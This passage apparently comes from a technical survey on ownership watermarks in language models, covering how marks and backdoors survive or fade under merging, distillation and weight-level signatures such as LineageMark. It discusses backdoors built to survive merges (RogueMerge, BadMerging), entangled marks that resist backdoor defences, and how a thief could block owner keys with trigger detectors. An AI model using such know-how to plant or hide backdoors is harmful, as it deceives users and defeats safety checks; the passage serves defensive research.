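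All these tests put the watermark in only one of the merged models. Publishers of base models are in a better position, because every model fine-tuned from the base starts with the watermark. Merging these models does not dilute it, just as merging does not dilute a backdoor in a shared base model, although fine-tuning may already have weakened the watermark in the individual models.

### Distilling a marked language model

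Yamabe and colleagues did not test distillation, but they expect their mark not to pass to a student, because ordinary inputs do not produce the secret answer. For students that learn only from text, this agrees with the results of Mansurov and colleagues, who found no transfer of conventional backdoors.

A student trained on the teacher's probabilities might keep part of the watermark, since ordinary backdoors partly transferred this way in those experiments. This is a realistic case because anyone who has downloaded a model can obtain its probabilities. But the students in those experiments showed the behaviour in their own words, so an ownership check that requires one exact answer could miss a watermark that had partly transferred.

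An owner who is mainly worried about distillation could mark the model's text instead of the model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* contrasts its approach with API watermarking, which marks an online service's answers so that the owner can recognise a student model trained on them. API watermarking suits a company that keeps its weights private. Some text marks influence which words the model selects, but Cong and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads the weights can choose a different selection procedure.

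### Writing the mark into the weights

Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, avoid triggers altogether. Their method is for open models that pass through several developers, each of whom wants to leave a signature. A developer's private key selects groups of weights and gives every selected weight a sign $\phi_e$ of +1 or −1. Each group stores one bit of the signature, which depends on the total

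$$z = \sum_e \phi_e W_e$$

A positive total means 1 and a negative one means 0. To write the signature, the developer slightly adjusts the weights until every total is on the correct side of zero by some margin.

Each signature has 32 bits. If an unrelated model's bits are effectively random, the chance that they all match is $2^{-32}$, or about one in 4.3 billion. To check for a signature, the developer needs the key and the suspect model's full weights, but not the original model or anyone else's key.

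Zhang and colleagues tested chains with three rounds of full fine-tuning and four signatures, using models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They report that earlier signatures remained readable after further training and after other developers had added their own. They did not test merging or distillation.

The formula suggests what merging would do. Because $z$ is a sum of weights, a merge with coefficient $\lambda$ scales the change in $z$ by $\lambda$. Suppose a group's total is −1 in the base model and marking raises it to +1. With a coefficient of 0.3, and no effect from the other models, the merged total is

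$$-1 + 0.3 \times 2 = -0.4$$

so the bit is wrong. LineageMark stores several copies of each bit in different matrices and combines them, which should help. The base model's totals are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, while marking always pushes in the correct direction. Merging would probably damage the signature gradually as the coefficient falls.

Distillation should remove the signature completely if the student starts with fresh weights. Even a student with the same base model as the teacher would have little to learn it from, because the signature should barely affect the teacher's output.

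### Removing attacks without removing marks

A developer who averages several models to weaken an unknown backdoor may also erase an ownership watermark, even if they don't intend theft. A failed ownership check is therefore weak evidence that a model was developed independently, especially if the model could be a merge.

Techniques that make watermarks harder to remove can also make attacks harder to remove. MergePrint trains a harmless signature to survive simulated merges, and RogueMerge later used the same basic idea for hostile behaviour. Yamabe and colleagues, who developed MergePrint, acknowledge that others could misuse it. Entangled watermarks, which share neurons with the model's ordinary skills, raise the same concern. Jia and colleagues found that three standard backdoor defences did not usefully remove them. In two datasets, pruning reduced the watermark's success rate below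 20% only by lowering the copied model's accuracy by more than 40 points. A hostile backdoor entangled in the same way might be just as hard to remove.

An attacker wants nobody to know that the backdoor exists, while an owner can announce a mark and hide only the key. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, treat ownership marks as one of four beneficial uses of backdoors, alongside triggers that enforce refusals, change the writing style or unlock restricted answers. They argue that beneficial triggers should typically be transparent. That makes sense for a trigger that enforces refusals, but an ownership key has to stay secret because a thief who knew it could train the mark away.

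A model hub could let owners register their watermarks, but it could not tell from a sealed commitment what the key does. Someone the hub trusts would have to open the commitment and confirm that the key's effect is harmless. Even then, the model could contain other, unregistered backdoors.

The response that a watermark's trigger produces should also be harmless to users and, unlike an attacker's, has to be rare in unrelated models. BadMerging benefits from a trigger that already works on the base model. An owner can't use such a trigger, because every other model derived from that base would respond to it too and be mistaken for a copy. A defence that repairs weaknesses in the base model might therefore stop some attacks but leave ownership watermarks in place.

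Proving ownership also depends on access to the model. In a dispute, the person running the model may be the thief, who could block the owner's keys with the same detectors used to find hostile triggers. Keys made of random characters would be fairly easy to block. A judge who can demand the weights avoids this problem, but an owner who can only query an online service does not.

An owner can work with a much lower success rate than most attackers need. Suppose cleaning reduces a backdoor's success rate to 20%. Most attacks would then fail, but an owner with 100 independent keys could still expect about 20 matches. If an unrelated model matches each key with probability 0.01, its chance of at least 20 matches is about $2.5 \times 10^{-20}$. In principle, a defence could therefore stop most attacks and still leave strong evidence of ownership. However, merging can remove that evidence too.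 With task arithmetic, reducing the marked model's share from 50% to 30% lowered the instructional fingerprint's success rate from 75% to 0%.
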